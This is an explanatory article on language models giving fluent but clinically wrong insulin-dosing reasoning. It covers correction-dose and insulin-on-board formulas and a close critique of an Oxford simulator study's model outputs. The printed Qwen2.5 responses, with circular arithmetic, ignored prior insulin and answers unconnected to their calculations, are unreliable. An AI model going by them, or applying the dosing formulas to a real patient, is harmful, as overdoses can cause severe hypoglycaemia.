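# Fluent but clinically wrong reasoning in language models: glucose trends, insulin needs and delayed drug action

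## What must be known before anyone suggests an insulin dose?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a question about insulin with fluent, well-organized reasoning that is clinically wrong. Models have misread whether a person's glucose was rising or falling, overestimated how much insulin the person needed, and left out insulin that was still working from an earlier dose. People who use insulin often adjust their own doses several times a day, and a large enough error can make someone collapse within hours. Recognizing these errors takes some basic physiology and arithmetic.

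### Type 1 diabetes and its treatment

Insulin is a hormone that makes muscle and fat take up glucose from the blood and limits how much the liver releases. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system has destroyed most or all of the pancreatic cells that produce insulin, so the person has to take it by injection or pump for life.

Insulin treatment imitates a healthy pancreas by combining two kinds of insulin. Background (or basal) insulin keeps glucose steady overnight and between meals. It is given as a long-acting injection or as a slow, continuous supply of rapid-acting insulin from a pump. Mealtime (or bolus) insulin is rapid-acting, and people take it to cover the carbohydrate in food or to bring down a high reading. *The Other Face of Insulin*, a review of insulin overdose, describes this combination as virtually always the treatment of choice in type 1 diabetes. According to the UCSF Diabetes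 Teaching Center, background insulin makes up about 40–50% of the daily total, and mealtime insulin makes up the rest. Many people with type 2 diabetes eventually need both kinds too.

Some pumps adjust the background insulin supply automatically. In these hybrid closed-loop systems, a control algorithm reads a glucose sensor and instructs the pump, but the user still has to enter the carbohydrate in each meal (Emerson, McConville and Guy, 2023, *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management*).

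### Glucose readings and their lag

Laboratories report glucose in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) or millimoles per litre (mmol/L); dividing a value in mg/dL by 18 converts it to mmol/L. The usual goal is to stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L), and time in range is the share of time a person spends between those limits. Glucose below 70 mg/dL is hypoglycaemia. The American Diabetes Association sets a second, more serious level below 54 mg/dL (3.0 mmol/L), a threshold that *Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results* associates with impaired brain function.

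Most glucose readings that a person might paste into a chatbot come from a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a sensor under the skin that reports every few minutes. It measures glucose in the fluid between cells, and glucose takes time to move there from the blood. The sensor's membranes, chemistry and smoothing software add further delay. *Expanding the horizon of continuous glucose monitoring*, a review of CGM in children's medicine, estimates the total lag at 8–10 minutes in steady conditions, with reports of up to 45 minutes. *Clinical performance evaluation of the SiJoy GS1 continuous glucose monitor* found a lag of about 15 minutes in healthy adults after a glucose drink.

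Sensor lag matters little while glucose is steady. But if blood glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute and the sensor runs ten minutes behind, a reading of 85 mg/dL means blood glucose is already at 65, which is hypoglycaemia. *A Comparison of the Interstitial and Blood Glucose Responses*, a trial with carbohydrate drinks, also found that sensor accuracy was reduced, particularly when glucose was falling or low.

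### Too much and too little

Too much insulin causes harm within hours. The brain needs a steady supply of glucose, and severe hypoglycaemia can cause unconsciousness, seizures, brain damage or death, according to the patient-safety page *High-Alert Medications*. Sugar by mouth usually treats a mild episode. A severe one may need an injection of glucagon (a hormone that raises glucose) or glucose into a vein, and glucose can fall again after the person seems to have recovered.

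Severe hypoglycaemia is a risk even in ordinary insulin treatment. The FDA label for NovoLog, a common rapid-acting insulin, reports that 17% of adults with type 1 diabetes who injected it in trials had severe hypoglycaemia within 24 weeks, defined as an episode with neurological symptoms that required another person's help or hospitalisation. The label cautions against comparing such rates between trials, but the figure gives an idea of how little room there is to overestimate a dose.

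Too little insulin usually causes harm more slowly than too much. Years of high glucose damage the eyes and nerves, and long-term control lowers that risk. A person who takes 1 U (one unit) too little for a correction will typically run high for a few hours and can correct again later. But when the body has almost no insulin, it breaks down fat for fuel and produces acids called ketones, and the resulting ketoacidosis is an emergency. Pump users are at risk because they have no long-acting insulin in reserve. Novo Nordisk's *Fiasp® is designed to increase the speed of initial insulin absorption* warns that a failed pump or infusion set can rapidly cause high glucose and ketoacidosis. Giving less when in doubt is therefore reasonable for a correction dose, but dangerous as a rule for all insulin.

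### Where the drug is, and what it is doing

Pharmacokinetics describes how fast a drug enters the blood, how high its level rises, and how quickly the body clears it. Pharmacodynamics describes the drug's effect, which for insulin means how strongly it is lowering glucose at each moment. This effect lags well behind the level of insulin in the blood.

Researchers measure the second curve with a glucose clamp. They inject insulin, then infuse glucose into a vein at whatever rate keeps the blood value constant. As *A review of modern insulin analogue pharmacokinetic and pharmacodynamic profiles* explains, the infusion rate then stands for the insulin's effect. Eli Lilly's *LYUMJEV- insulin lispro-aabc injection, solution*, the US label for one of the faster products, gives clamp results from 42 healthy volunteers at three doses:

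| Dose | First measurable effect | Peak effect | Effect back to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 U | about 17 min | about 120 min | about 4.6 h |
| 15 U | about 17 min | about 138 min | about 6.2 h |
| 30 U | about 15 min | about 174 min | about 7.3 h |

The insulin reaches the bloodstream about one minute after injection, and its level peaks at 57 minutes. With the 15 U dose, the effect keeps strengthening for about 80 minutes after the blood level starts to fall. This late action is the delayed pharmacodynamic effect. Older products behave similarly. In a 20 U clamp study in Eli Lilly's *HUMALOG- insulin lispro injection, solution*, the blood level peaked at a median of 1.0 hour and the effect at 2.4 hours, though the time of peak effect ranged from 0.5 to 4.7 hours between individuals. The FDA label for NovoLog gives a peak blood level at 40–50 minutes, the greatest effect between 1 and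 3 hours, and a duration of 3 to 5 hours.

Bigger doses last longer, as the table shows, so "rapid-acting insulin lasts four hours" is at best a rule for small doses. The same dose also affects the same person differently from day to day, and no formula can remove that variation. In the Lyumjev studies, the day-to-day standard deviation of a dose's total glucose-lowering effect in the same person was 27% of the average. If a correction at home varied as much, a dose that lowers glucose by 100 mg/dL on average would lower it by less than 73 or more than 127 mg/dL on about one day in three.

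### From a day's insulin to a single dose

Calculating an insulin dose starts with total daily insulin, which is all the background and mealtime insulin a person uses in a day. For someone who already takes insulin, this figure comes from their records. For someone starting full insulin replacement, the UCSF Diabetes Teaching Center estimates it as 0.55 units per kilogram of body weight, or weight in pounds divided by four, which gives 40 units for a person who weighs 160 pounds. The center warns that this estimate may be too high for people who still make some insulin and too low for people with insulin resistance.

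Two personal settings follow from that total. The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit covers, and a common first guess is 500 divided by total daily insulin: 500 ÷ 40, or about 12 grams per unit. The correction factor, also called the insulin sensitivity factor, is the fall in glucose to expect from one unit. The 1800 rule estimates it:

correction factor = 1800 ÷ total daily insulin

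At 40 U a day, the correction factor is 45 mg/dL (2.5 mmol/L) per unit. A person with a higher factor is more sensitive to insulin and needs a smaller dose, a relationship that is easy to get backwards. Overestimating total daily insulin lowers the factor and so increases every correction dose.

Both rules are starting points for a clinician to adjust. Correction factors range from about 15 to 100 mg/dL per unit or more, and sensitivity changes with activity, stress and time of day, so one person may need a ratio of 8 grams per unit at breakfast and 15 at lunch. *The 1800 Rule For Determining Your Correction Factor* adds that 1800 suits people whose background insulin is about half their total, and that the factor is of little use until the background dose is right. If background insulin is already too high, a correction dose that looks right can cause low blood sugar.

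### Insulin on board

Insulin on board is insulin already given that has not finished acting. A correction that ignores it counts the same insulin twice, and the overlapping effects add up, which clinicians call insulin stacking. The simplest estimate assumes that a dose fades in a straight line over the duration of insulin action, the time for which one dose goes on lowering glucose:

insulin on board = dose × (1 − hours since the dose ÷ duration of insulin action)

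The estimate is zero after the full duration. Some commercial pumps use this calculation. *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* gives the example of 10 U delivered two hours ago with a four-hour duration, which leaves 5 U. If there were several earlier doses, the amounts remaining from each are added together.

An ordinary correction then works as follows:

correction dose = (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − insulin on board

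If a person's glucose is 220 mg/dL (12.2 mmol/L), their target is 120 mg/dL and their correction factor is 50 mg/dL per unit, the correction dose is (220 − 120) ÷ 50 = 2 U. If they also took a 2 U correction two hours ago and their insulin acts for four hours, half of that dose, 1 U, is still to act, so the new dose is 1 U. The remaining unit and the new one should each lower glucose by 50 mg/dL, bringing it to 120.

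At a meal, the calculation adds the grams of carbohydrate divided by the carbohydrate ratio. The dose then depends on how the design subtracts insulin on board. The tubeless pump subtracts it only from the correction part. *AIDCare*, a prototype that combines AI assistance with a clinician-supervised dose calculator, subtracts it from the whole sum and does not allow a result below zero or above a set maximum. Suppose a meal calls for 6 U, the correction for 2 U, and 3 U are still on board. The *AIDCare* formula gives 5 U, while a calculator that reduces only the correction, but not below zero, gives 6 U.

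The straight line is crude, because insulin acts weakly at first, then strongly, then with a long tail. *Feature Transformation for Efficient Blood Glucose Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes* uses a curve in which activity peaks 65 to 75 minutes after the dose and fades over about six hours. *An Improved PID Algorithm Based on Insulin-on-Board Estimate for Blood Glucose Control* treats the insulin as passing through two compartments in turn, each emptying at a rate *k* that depends on the person's duration of action. What remains in the two together is the insulin on board, and for a single dose the equations reduce to

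insulin on board = dose × (1 + *kt*) × e^(−*kt*)

where *t* is the time since the dose and activity peaks at *t* = 1/*k*. Setting that peak at 75 minutes gives these remainders for a 10 U dose, beside the straight line with a four-hour duration:

| Hours since dose | Straight line | Two compartments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 U | 8.1 U |
| 2 | 5.0 U | 5.2 U |
| 3 | 2.5 U | 3.1 U |
| 4 | 0 U | 1.7 U |
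| 6 | 0 U | 0.5 U |

The estimates nearly agree at two hours. By four hours, the straight-line estimate is zero, but the curve still shows 1.7 U of active insulin, enough to lower glucose by 85 mg/dL at a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit.

Either way, the answer depends on the duration someone entered. If that setting is too short, the pump treats insulin that is still active as finished and recommends more. *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas* notes that there is no agreed standard for the duration and that many patients and clinicians enter times that are too short. For hospitals, *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* recommends a less precise safeguard, which is to give a rapid-acting correction only when more than three hours have passed since the last rapid-acting dose.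 By the table's estimates, a quarter to a third of that earlier dose would still be active after three hours.

Newer calculators also account for the glucose trend, the direction and speed of change. *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* describes the one in the Omnipod 5 pump, which can raise a suggested dose by up to 30% when glucose is rising and cut it by up to 100% when glucose is falling. The larger limit on cuts fits the greater danger of giving too much insulin.

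### Why people put these questions to language models

A language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. It builds an answer one fragment at a time, based on everything before it. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. Writing out the steps tends to help with problems like the correction above, because each intermediate result becomes part of the text the model continues from. But the model can still leave out a necessary step. For example, it can correctly divide 100 by 50 and never mention the earlier injection, and the paragraph will still read as complete.

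People wanted software to calculate insulin doses long before chatbots could do it. *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose*, a 2015 assessment, counted at least 105,000 patients who had downloaded the apps it examined. A calculator needs the correct number in each field, while a language model accepts a question in ordinary words, including details such as a run before lunch or a cold that started yesterday. It can also describe in prose two weeks of glucose sensor readings, which many patients find hard to interpret and clinicians interpret differently.

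Healey, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A case study on using a large language model*, tested that last use with GPT-4, a model now several generations old. They gave it ten simulated 14-day CGM records and let it write and run its own code. It computed nine of ten standard measures correctly in every record. Its summaries were mostly sound, but two clinicians who graded them found some unsafe statements. One described glucose as "relatively stable" when it was persistently high. Others presented high glucose as a concern in a patient whose control was good, and the clinicians feared this could lead the patient to overcorrect and cause hypoglycaemia.

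## What did the Oxford simulator study find in the models' reasoning?

In *Are Large Language Models Dynamic Treatment Planners?*, published in August 2025, Oxford engineers Luo and Zhu had language models control insulin for simulated people with type 1 diabetes and then examined the models' written reasoning. Some of the models controlled glucose about as well as software trained for the task, but their reasoning contained serious clinical errors. Luo's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, reprints the study with its full prompts and four complete responses, so readers can check the reasoning line by line.

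### The patients, the score and the prompts

A dynamic treatment regime is a treatment plan that changes with the patient's condition, and insulin dosing is a standard example. Engineers often automate such plans with reinforcement learning, in which software learns over many trials to favour the actions that bring the most reward. This training takes a lot of simulated experience, and building clinical knowledge into it is awkward. Luo and Zhu asked whether a language model could do the same job without such training, using only written instructions.

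The study's virtual patients came from *DTR-Bench*, a test platform that Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had built for reinforcement learning in diabetes, cancer and sepsis. Its diabetes component is *Simglucose* (Xie, 2018), a Python version of the 2008 UVa/Padova simulator, which is a set of equations for how food and insulin change glucose. The FDA approved the original simulator as a substitute for animal trials, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020), but Xie's version is for research only. Luo and Zhu used twelve of its 30 virtual patients: four adults, four adolescents and four children.

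Every 15 minutes, the model received a text record of recent glucose readings and insulin doses and returned an insulin rate between 0 and 9 U/h. The simulated pump delivered insulin at that rate for the next 15 minutes, so it could give at most 2.25 U per step (9 U/h × 0.25 h). There was no separate mealtime injection, so this rate had to cover both background and mealtime insulin. An episode lasted up to 64 steps, or 16 hours, and ended early if glucose fell below 40 mg/dL (2.2 mmol/L) or rose above 500 mg/dL (27.8 mmol/L).

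The score for an episode is the sum of the rewards for each step. The reward depends on a risk index that is zero at a glucose level of about 112 mg/dL and rises in both directions, to about 8 at either 70 or 180 mg/dL and about 36 at 40 mg/dL. By the formula in the paper's appendix, a step earns 1 point minus a hundredth of the risk index, and an episode that ends early loses 100 points. That penalty is larger than the 64 points earned by a flawless 16 hours, so the score depends heavily on whether the patient reached a dangerous extreme. Luo and Zhu report the score as a percentage, which they call the normalised return.

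They tested two families of models from 2024 that anyone can download: Qwen2.5 from Alibaba and Llama 3 from Meta. The sizes ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and names such as "7B" give that size in billions. Each model worked under several prompts:

| Prompt | What it contained | What the model had to write |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | A target of 70–140 mg/dL, the dose limits, and a note that insulin acts with a delay | A number only |
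| Expert knowledge | The basic prompt plus safety rules and advice on food and exercise | A number only |
| Chain of thought | The expert prompt plus an instruction to analyse the situation step by step | Reasoning, then a number |
| Meal reasoning | The chain-of-thought prompt plus instructions to estimate the correction factor and total daily insulin and to consider any meal | Reasoning, then a number |

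The expert prompt contained the advice that the models later failed to follow. A line headed "Insulin Stacking Awareness" told the model to consider the accumulated dose and its delayed effect. The prompt also told the model to choose a lower dose, or none, when uncertain.

### How well the models controlled glucose

Luo and Zhu compared the language models with two kinds of trained agent: DQN, which chose among 11 fixed dose levels, and PPO, which could choose any rate in the range. The best was a DQN agent trained on children, with an overall return of 66.1%. A chart in Luo's thesis gives the scores by age group for the language models under the expert prompt. These are the larger ones:

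| Normalised return (%) | Adults | Adolescents | Children | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained agent | 78.1 | 79.7 | 40.2 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.3 | 73.7 | 20.3 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 87.6 | 67.1 | 31.6 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.7 | 66.9 | 18.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89.9 | 76.6 | 20.4 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.0 | 58.0 | 8.5 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.4 | 59.2 | 16.5 | 52.0 |

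The text reports scores of about 62% each for Qwen2.5 at 7B, 14B and 32B, but in the chart the 62.3% listed for the 32B model appears to belong to the 72B model. Either way, an untrained 7B model came within four points of the best trained agent. The gains were almost all in adults, whose glucose changes more slowly. No language model matched the trained agent in adolescents or children.

The language models could choose any rate from 0 to 9 U/h for every patient, which may explain part of their difficulty with children. The nine-year-old in both of the study's detailed examples needs 17.47 U a day, an average of 0.73 U/h. The top rate is twelve times that, and one step at that rate delivers 13% of the child's daily insulin. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* describes agents whose dose range depended on the patient, and much of that range corresponded to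 no insulin. When the researchers removed the zero-insulin part for what appears to be the same virtual child, catastrophic failures rose from 0% to 6.6%.

It was easier to make the language models cautious than the DQN agents. Luo and Zhu made some DQN agents favour a dose of zero whenever they experimented. This raised the overall return of the agent trained on adults from 27.7% to 44.9%, but cut the return of the agent trained on children from 66.1% to 36.3%. They attribute the drop to too little insulin, which led to severe high glucose during training. Adding the expert advice to the language models only required pasting in text, and it improved results in both families.

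### More reasoning, more insulin

The Qwen2.5 models often gave more insulin when asked to reason before answering. Time in range improved while glucose was stable, but severe hypoglycaemia became more common, fewer simulated patients survived the full episode, and the normalised return fell. Luo and Zhu report that the 7B model repeatedly raised the insulin rate quickly in response to a brief high, the doses accumulated, and glucose then fell too low. Llama 3 models, however, generally did better with chain of thought than without it.

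The calculation itself is one likely cause. A model that calculates a full correction every 15 minutes, without allowing for insulin on board, will prescribe much of the same correction again at the next step. A model that picks a dose without calculating it may pick a smaller one.

The paper is inconsistent on whether chain of thought harms larger models less. In a comparison of prompts, Luo and Zhu report that it lowered Qwen2.5's performance "especially in models exceeding 10B parameters". In their next analysis of the same family, they write that larger models mitigate the harm. They also say the 72B model adjusted doses more finely with chain of thought, with no significant increase in hypoglycaemia risk. They do not reconcile these statements, so we can't tell from the study whether larger models are safer when they use chain of thought.

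Adding instructions about meals did not significantly improve any model on any measure. The smaller models gave even more insulin and scored worse on return, time in range and survival. The largest model returned to about the level it had reached without the meal instructions. The task was close to impossible as set, because the record showed that the patient had eaten but not how much.

### A high reading before breakfast

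Luo and Zhu examine two moments in detail, both with the nine-year-old and both under the meal-reasoning prompt. At 05:00 on the first day, the child's glucose is 164.02 mg/dL (9.1 mmol/L), with no meal and no earlier insulin on record. The prompt gives the child's age but not the weight, correction factor or total daily insulin, so the model has to estimate them. The response of Qwen2.5 7B, as printed in the thesis, goes like this:

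| What the 7B model wrote | Check |
|---|---|
| The correction factor is the insulin needed to lower glucose by 100 mg/dL, about 0.5 U for a child | An unusual definition, but usable: one unit would lower glucose by 200 mg/dL |
| Total daily insulin is 15 to 30 U | A fair estimate, since the true figure is 17.47 U, but the model makes no further use of it |
| Dose = (164.02 − 80) ÷ 0.5 | Treats 0.5 U per 100 mg/dL as 0.5 mg/dL per unit; the answer would be 168 U |
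| = 164.02 ÷ 0.5 | The subtraction has vanished; the answer would be 328 U |
| = 32.804 U | The decimal point has moved one place |
| = 131.22 U/h over 15 minutes | A correct conversion of a wrong dose |
| This is over the limit, so a "reasonable" rate is 5 U/h | No calculation leads to 5 |

The model started with a cautious correction factor of 0.5 U per 100 mg/dL. Luo and Zhu call this factor implausible, but it implies a child who is very sensitive to insulin and needs little of it. Applied correctly, it gives a dose of 84 ÷ 100 × 0.5 = 0.42 U. The model reached 32.8 U because it mixed up the units, dropped a term and misplaced a decimal point. That dose is nearly twice the child's daily insulin requirement and above the range the model had just written down.

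Luo and Zhu say the model clipped its result of 131 to 5 U/h, but clipping it to the permitted range would give 9 U/h. The model abandoned the calculation and gave a number that looked sensible, so someone who read only the answer would not know that it had calculated 131.

Qwen2.5 72B wrote a much better response. It assumed a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit and a target of 105 mg/dL, the midpoint of the range in the prompt. From a reading of 159.86 mg/dL, it calculated a correction of 54.86 ÷ 50 = 1.10 U, converted this to 4.39 U/h, correctly noted that there was no earlier insulin to stack, and answered 4. The weak point was the assumed correction factor, which didn't match the model's own estimate of total daily insulin. It estimated 15 to 30 U, which by the 1800 rule gives factors of 120 to 60 mg/dL per unit and a correction of only 0.46 to 0.91 U.

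Over 15 minutes, a rate of 5 U/h delivers 1.25 U and 4 U/h delivers 1.0 U. The two models prescribed nearly the same dose, although one model's calculation rested on a questionable assumption and the other's was incoherent. Checking only the final dose would barely distinguish them.

### How much insulin did the child need?

Luo and Zhu give the optimal correction as about 2.36 U, based on a correction factor of 25 mg/dL per unit. The calculation is (164.02 − 105) ÷ 25 = 2.36. By that standard, they judge that the 72B model gave too little insulin and showed a "conservative bias". But one step can deliver no more than 2.25 U, so no model could have given 2.36 U in a single answer.

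The factor of 25 also looks wrong for this child. With total daily insulin of 17.47 U, the 1800 rule gives a factor of about 103 mg/dL per unit (1800 ÷ 17.47). A factor of 25 would fit someone who uses 72 U a day.

The number seems to come from the child's settings, which Luo's thesis lists in a box beside each example as "Carbohydrate Factor (CF)" 42.72, "Correction Ratio (CR)" 25 and total daily insulin 17.47. Diabetes calculators normally use CF for the correction factor and CR for the carbohydrate ratio, so the box seems to have the two names swapped. The 500 rule supports this reading, because 500 ÷ 17.47 gives a carbohydrate ratio of 28.6 grams per unit, close to 25. The reference dose therefore appears to be a glucose difference divided by a carbohydrate ratio.

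If 42.72 is the simulator's own correction factor for the child, the dose becomes 1.38 U, but that setting is itself open to question. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* gives a correction factor of 103.02 and a carbohydrate ratio of 28.62 for child#001, a nine-year-old with the same total daily insulin. Its authors calculated both values using the 1800 and 500 rules, and they report that their values differ from those supplied with the simulator and led to better performance in practice.

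The choice of factor changes the verdict on both models. With a target of 105 mg/dL and the reading each model reported, the doses compare as follows:

| Correction factor (mg/dL per unit) | Dose for the 7B model's reading | The 7B model gave 1.25 U | Dose for the 72B model's reading | The 72B model gave 1.0 U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (used in the paper) | 2.36 U | About half | 2.19 U | About half |
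| 42.72 (box in the thesis) | 1.38 U | Slightly too little | 1.28 U | About a fifth too little |
| 103.02 (1800 rule) | 0.57 U | More than double | 0.53 U | Nearly double |

At a factor of 103 mg/dL per unit, 1.25 U would lower the child's glucose by 129 mg/dL, from 164 to 35. At a factor of 25, the same dose would lower it to 133. These projections assume background insulin continues as usual. In the simulator, the same rate also supplies the background insulin, so a model could undo part of an overdose by setting the rate to zero for the next few steps, which someone who injects 1.25 U cannot do.

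The 7B model divided by a number in the wrong units, and the people who assessed its answer seem to have divided by the wrong one of two similarly named settings. Both errors were easy to miss because the results looked plausible. The reference dose is a small part of the study and does not affect the scores, which come from the simulated glucose. But the claim that the 72B model underdosed the child depends on it. Under the better-supported factors, that model's dose was either slightly low or nearly twice what it should have been.

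### Falling glucose after a meal

The later moment comes at 06:45, after the child has eaten. The glucose record that accompanies this example starts with the same reading but shows a rate of 3 U/h after it instead of 5, so it is not a continuation of the earlier response:

| Time | Glucose (mg/dL) | Insulin dose on record |
|---|---|---|
| 05:00 | 164.02 | 0 U |
| 05:15 | 163.42 | 0.75 U |
| 05:30 (child eats) | 161.53 | 2.25 U |
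| 05:45 | 183.25 | 0.25 U |
| 06:00 | 180.17 | 0 U |
| 06:15 | 157.88 | 0 U |
| 06:30 | 126.18 | 0.08 U |
| 06:45 | 96.04 | 0 U |

Glucose is in range at 96 mg/dL (5.3 mmol/L), but it has fallen by 30 mg/dL in 15 minutes and by 87 mg/dL in an hour. The child has received 3.3 U of insulin in total, and more than 2 U is still active, whether calculated with a straight line over four hours or the two-compartment curve. At the lower of the two plausible correction factors, 42.72 mg/dL per unit, those 2 U would lower glucose by another 85 mg/dL, and only the rest of the meal would prevent severe hypoglycaemia. The sensible insulin rate is zero, and a caregiver would be getting sugar ready.

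Qwen2.5 7B answered 2.84 U/h, or 0.71 U over the step. Its reasoning again had numbered headings and formulas. It defined a factor as 100 divided by a glucose level, used a target of 120 mg/dL, and got 0.83. It then multiplied 0.83 by the same 120 to get a daily insulin requirement of 99.6 U. Dividing 100 by a target and multiplying by the same target always gives 100 (the 99.6 is due to rounding), so this method would give every patient a requirement of about 100 U a day. The estimate was 5.7 times this child's actual requirement of 17.47 U.

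The rest of the response also contained errors. The model used 0.83 as the correction factor, which means that a unit of insulin lowers glucose by less than 1 mg/dL. It multiplied this by the daily total and divided by 24 to get an hourly rate, a formula with no clinical meaning, and miscalculated the result as 3.34 instead of 3.44. Finally, it subtracted 0.5 U/h for the meal, even though a meal raises glucose and calls for more insulin. In this case, the mistake happened to reduce the dose.

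Luo and Zhu point out that the response never mentions the earlier insulin. The calculation also leaves out the current glucose reading, which is even more basic. The model would have reached 2.84 U/h by the same steps if the child's glucose had been 60 or 300. Nothing in the response shows that the model used the readings at all, so calling this a misread trend understates the error.

Qwen2.5 72B made a subtler error. It reported a meal at 06:15 and a glucose of 124.84 mg/dL, up from 112.03 mg/dL fifteen minutes earlier. Its estimate of total daily insulin, 22.5 U, was about 29% too high, but it correctly applied the 1800 rule to that figure to get a correction factor of 80. It set a target of 120 mg/dL, which it wrongly called the midpoint of the safe range, and calculated a correction of 4.84 ÷ 80 = 0.06 U. Although this was almost no extra insulin, the model then noted that glucose was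 rising and increased the rate from 2.5 to 3.0 U/h.

Over 15 minutes, 3.0 U/h delivers 0.75 U, twelve times the correction the model had just calculated. Over a day, that rate would deliver 72 U, more than three times the model's estimate of the child's needs. The model had also listed the rates for the previous two steps, 2.0 and 2.5 U/h, which together delivered about 1.1 U. By the model's own correction factor, that insulin would eventually lower glucose by about 90 mg/dL, from 125 to 35. Only the meal could justify giving more, and the model never estimated how much insulin the child needed for it.

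Luo and Zhu conclude that the model reacted to a brief rise that would probably have corrected itself. This is plausible but hard to verify. The caption describes the two models' observations as identical, but the readings the 72B model cites do not match the printed record, either here or at 05:00, so the example does not show the longer trend that model supposedly ignored. Each model may have been treating the child in a separate run. Glucose often keeps rising for some time after food, so a rise half an hour after eating could also have been the start of a larger one. A firmer criticism is that the model decided to increase insulin without counting the insulin it had already given.

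### Four kinds of error

Luo and Zhu sort the failures into four categories. One, "arithmetic hallucination", covers invalid or circular calculation, and the 7B model produced both kinds, in its 32.8 U correction and its 99.6 U daily total. A reader with a calculator can find these errors in the model's written reasoning.

"Lack of temporal abstraction" means failing to use the history of meals and insulin, and reacting to short-term changes in glucose instead of the longer trend. Both responses at 06:45 show this error. It is harder to spot because every sentence in the response can be true. The 72B model correctly stated that glucose had risen by 12.81 mg/dL, but it left out other relevant information.

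"Aggressive dosing under uncertainty" is the tendency to give too much insulin early on or when the trend is unclear. The 05:00 example is weak support for this category, because both models gave less than the paper's own reference dose. It counts as overdosing only under the 1800 rule. The group results are better evidence, because Qwen2.5 models gave more insulin and caused more severe lows when they reasoned step by step.

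The remaining category, "inconsistent internal reasoning", covers steps that contradict each other or fail to constrain the answer. The 7B model went from 131 U/h to 5, and the 72B model went from a correction of 0.06 U to a dose of 0.75 U. One response can fall into several categories. At 06:45, for example, the 7B model miscalculated the child's needs, ignored the history and gave insulin when it should have given none.

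Luo and Zhu attribute much of the problem to the format, which requires a definite answer at every step even though the situation often calls for waiting. The format cannot be the whole explanation, because zero was always a permitted answer and the prompt recommended it when the model was unsure.

### Limits of the evidence

Luo and Zhu chose the two examples as illustrations, both from the same virtual child in the age group where the models did worst. The study shows that these errors can occur and what they look like, but the researchers did not count how often each category occurred across the full set of responses. The study also does not show that a particular error in the text caused a particular low, because the scores come from whole episodes and the errors from single responses.

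Average scores can also hide rare but severe failures. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, one trained agent had 20 catastrophic failures in 9,000 simulated ten-day runs. A smaller evaluation of the same agent found none, even though it covered more than 12 years of simulated data. According to the paper, the simulator also may not capture how people differ or how one person's response to insulin changes over time.

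The models are old. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 date from 2024, and the 7B model that moved a decimal point was small even then. The models reasoned only because a prompt told them to, whereas many later models have been trained specifically to work through problems. Better arithmetic would remove some of these errors but would not by itself make a model account for insulin given earlier, and the 72B model's response at 06:45 was wrong despite correct arithmetic. Later studies have directly tested how well newer models read glucose trends.

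## How do models misread a glucose trend?

Qwen2.5 72B raised the child's insulin after a brief rise in glucose, based on two readings from a longer record. This is one of several ways to misread glucose data. A model can get a value wrong, attach a correct value to the wrong time, or mistake the change between the last two readings for the trend. It can also describe the trend correctly but explain it wrongly. Distinguishing these errors is useful because they lead to different doses.

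### One record, several doses

Suppose a CGM record shows 190, 176, 163, 151, 140 and 144 mg/dL at 15-minute intervals. The last difference is +4, so anyone who compares only the final two readings will say that glucose is rising. To find the trend over the whole 75 minutes, we fit a straight line to all six readings. The least-squares line is the one with the smallest total of squared gaps between line and readings, and its slope is

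slope = Σ(*t* − mean *t*)(*g* − mean *g*) ÷ Σ(*t* − mean *t*)²

where *t* numbers the readings from 1 to 6 and *g* is glucose. Here that gives −175 ÷ 17.5 = −10 mg/dL per step, or about −0.7 mg/dL per minute. Glucose has been falling.

The slope of a glucose trend depends on which readings are used to calculate it. Here it is −12.5 per step over the first five readings and −3.5 over the last three. Glucose is falling in both windows, but more than three times as fast in the first.

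The dose calculation uses the target of 120 mg/dL and the correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit from the earlier correction example. As a simple rule, it corrects the glucose expected 30 minutes from now. The last column of the table shows where glucose would end up if it kept falling for another hour, from 144 to 104 mg/dL, and the new dose also had its full effect.

| What the model makes of the record | Expected in 30 min (mg/dL) | Dose | Where glucose ends up (mg/dL) |
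|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 144, falling by 10 per step | 124 | 0.08 U | 100 |
| Last difference taken for the trend: 144, rising by 4 per step | 152 | 0.64 U | 72 |
| Wrong value: 144 read as 174, which also flattens the slope | 163 | 0.85 U | 61 |
| Wrong time: list read as newest first, so 190 and rising by 10 per step | 210 | 1.80 U | 14 |
| Wrong explanation: falling, but only because of earlier insulin that has now finished | 144 | 0.48 U | 80 |

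A dose of 0.08 U is effectively no dose. The other doses look small too, but many insulin pens deliver only whole units, and on one of these 0.64 U rounds up to 1 U, which would take glucose to 54 mg/dL. Reading the list backwards is the most dangerous mistake here, even though the model would quote every number correctly.

A wrong explanation is the hardest error to see in the numbers, because the model reads the slope correctly but makes a claim about the body that the glucose record can't confirm. Sometimes the model's explanation contradicts its recommended dose. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) describes a detector for such cases and gives the example of a model that writes "glucose is falling rapidly" while recommending a massive bolus.

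### What sensor noise and lag add

CGM readings contain some random error. If, for illustration, the errors were independent with a standard deviation of 5 mg/dL, the difference between two readings would have a standard deviation of about 7 mg/dL (5 × √2), so noise could easily produce a rise of 4 mg/dL. The slope over six readings would have a standard error of only 1.2 mg/dL per step (5 ÷ √17.5). A slope of −10 mg/dL per step is more than eight times that size, so noise can't plausibly account for the fall.

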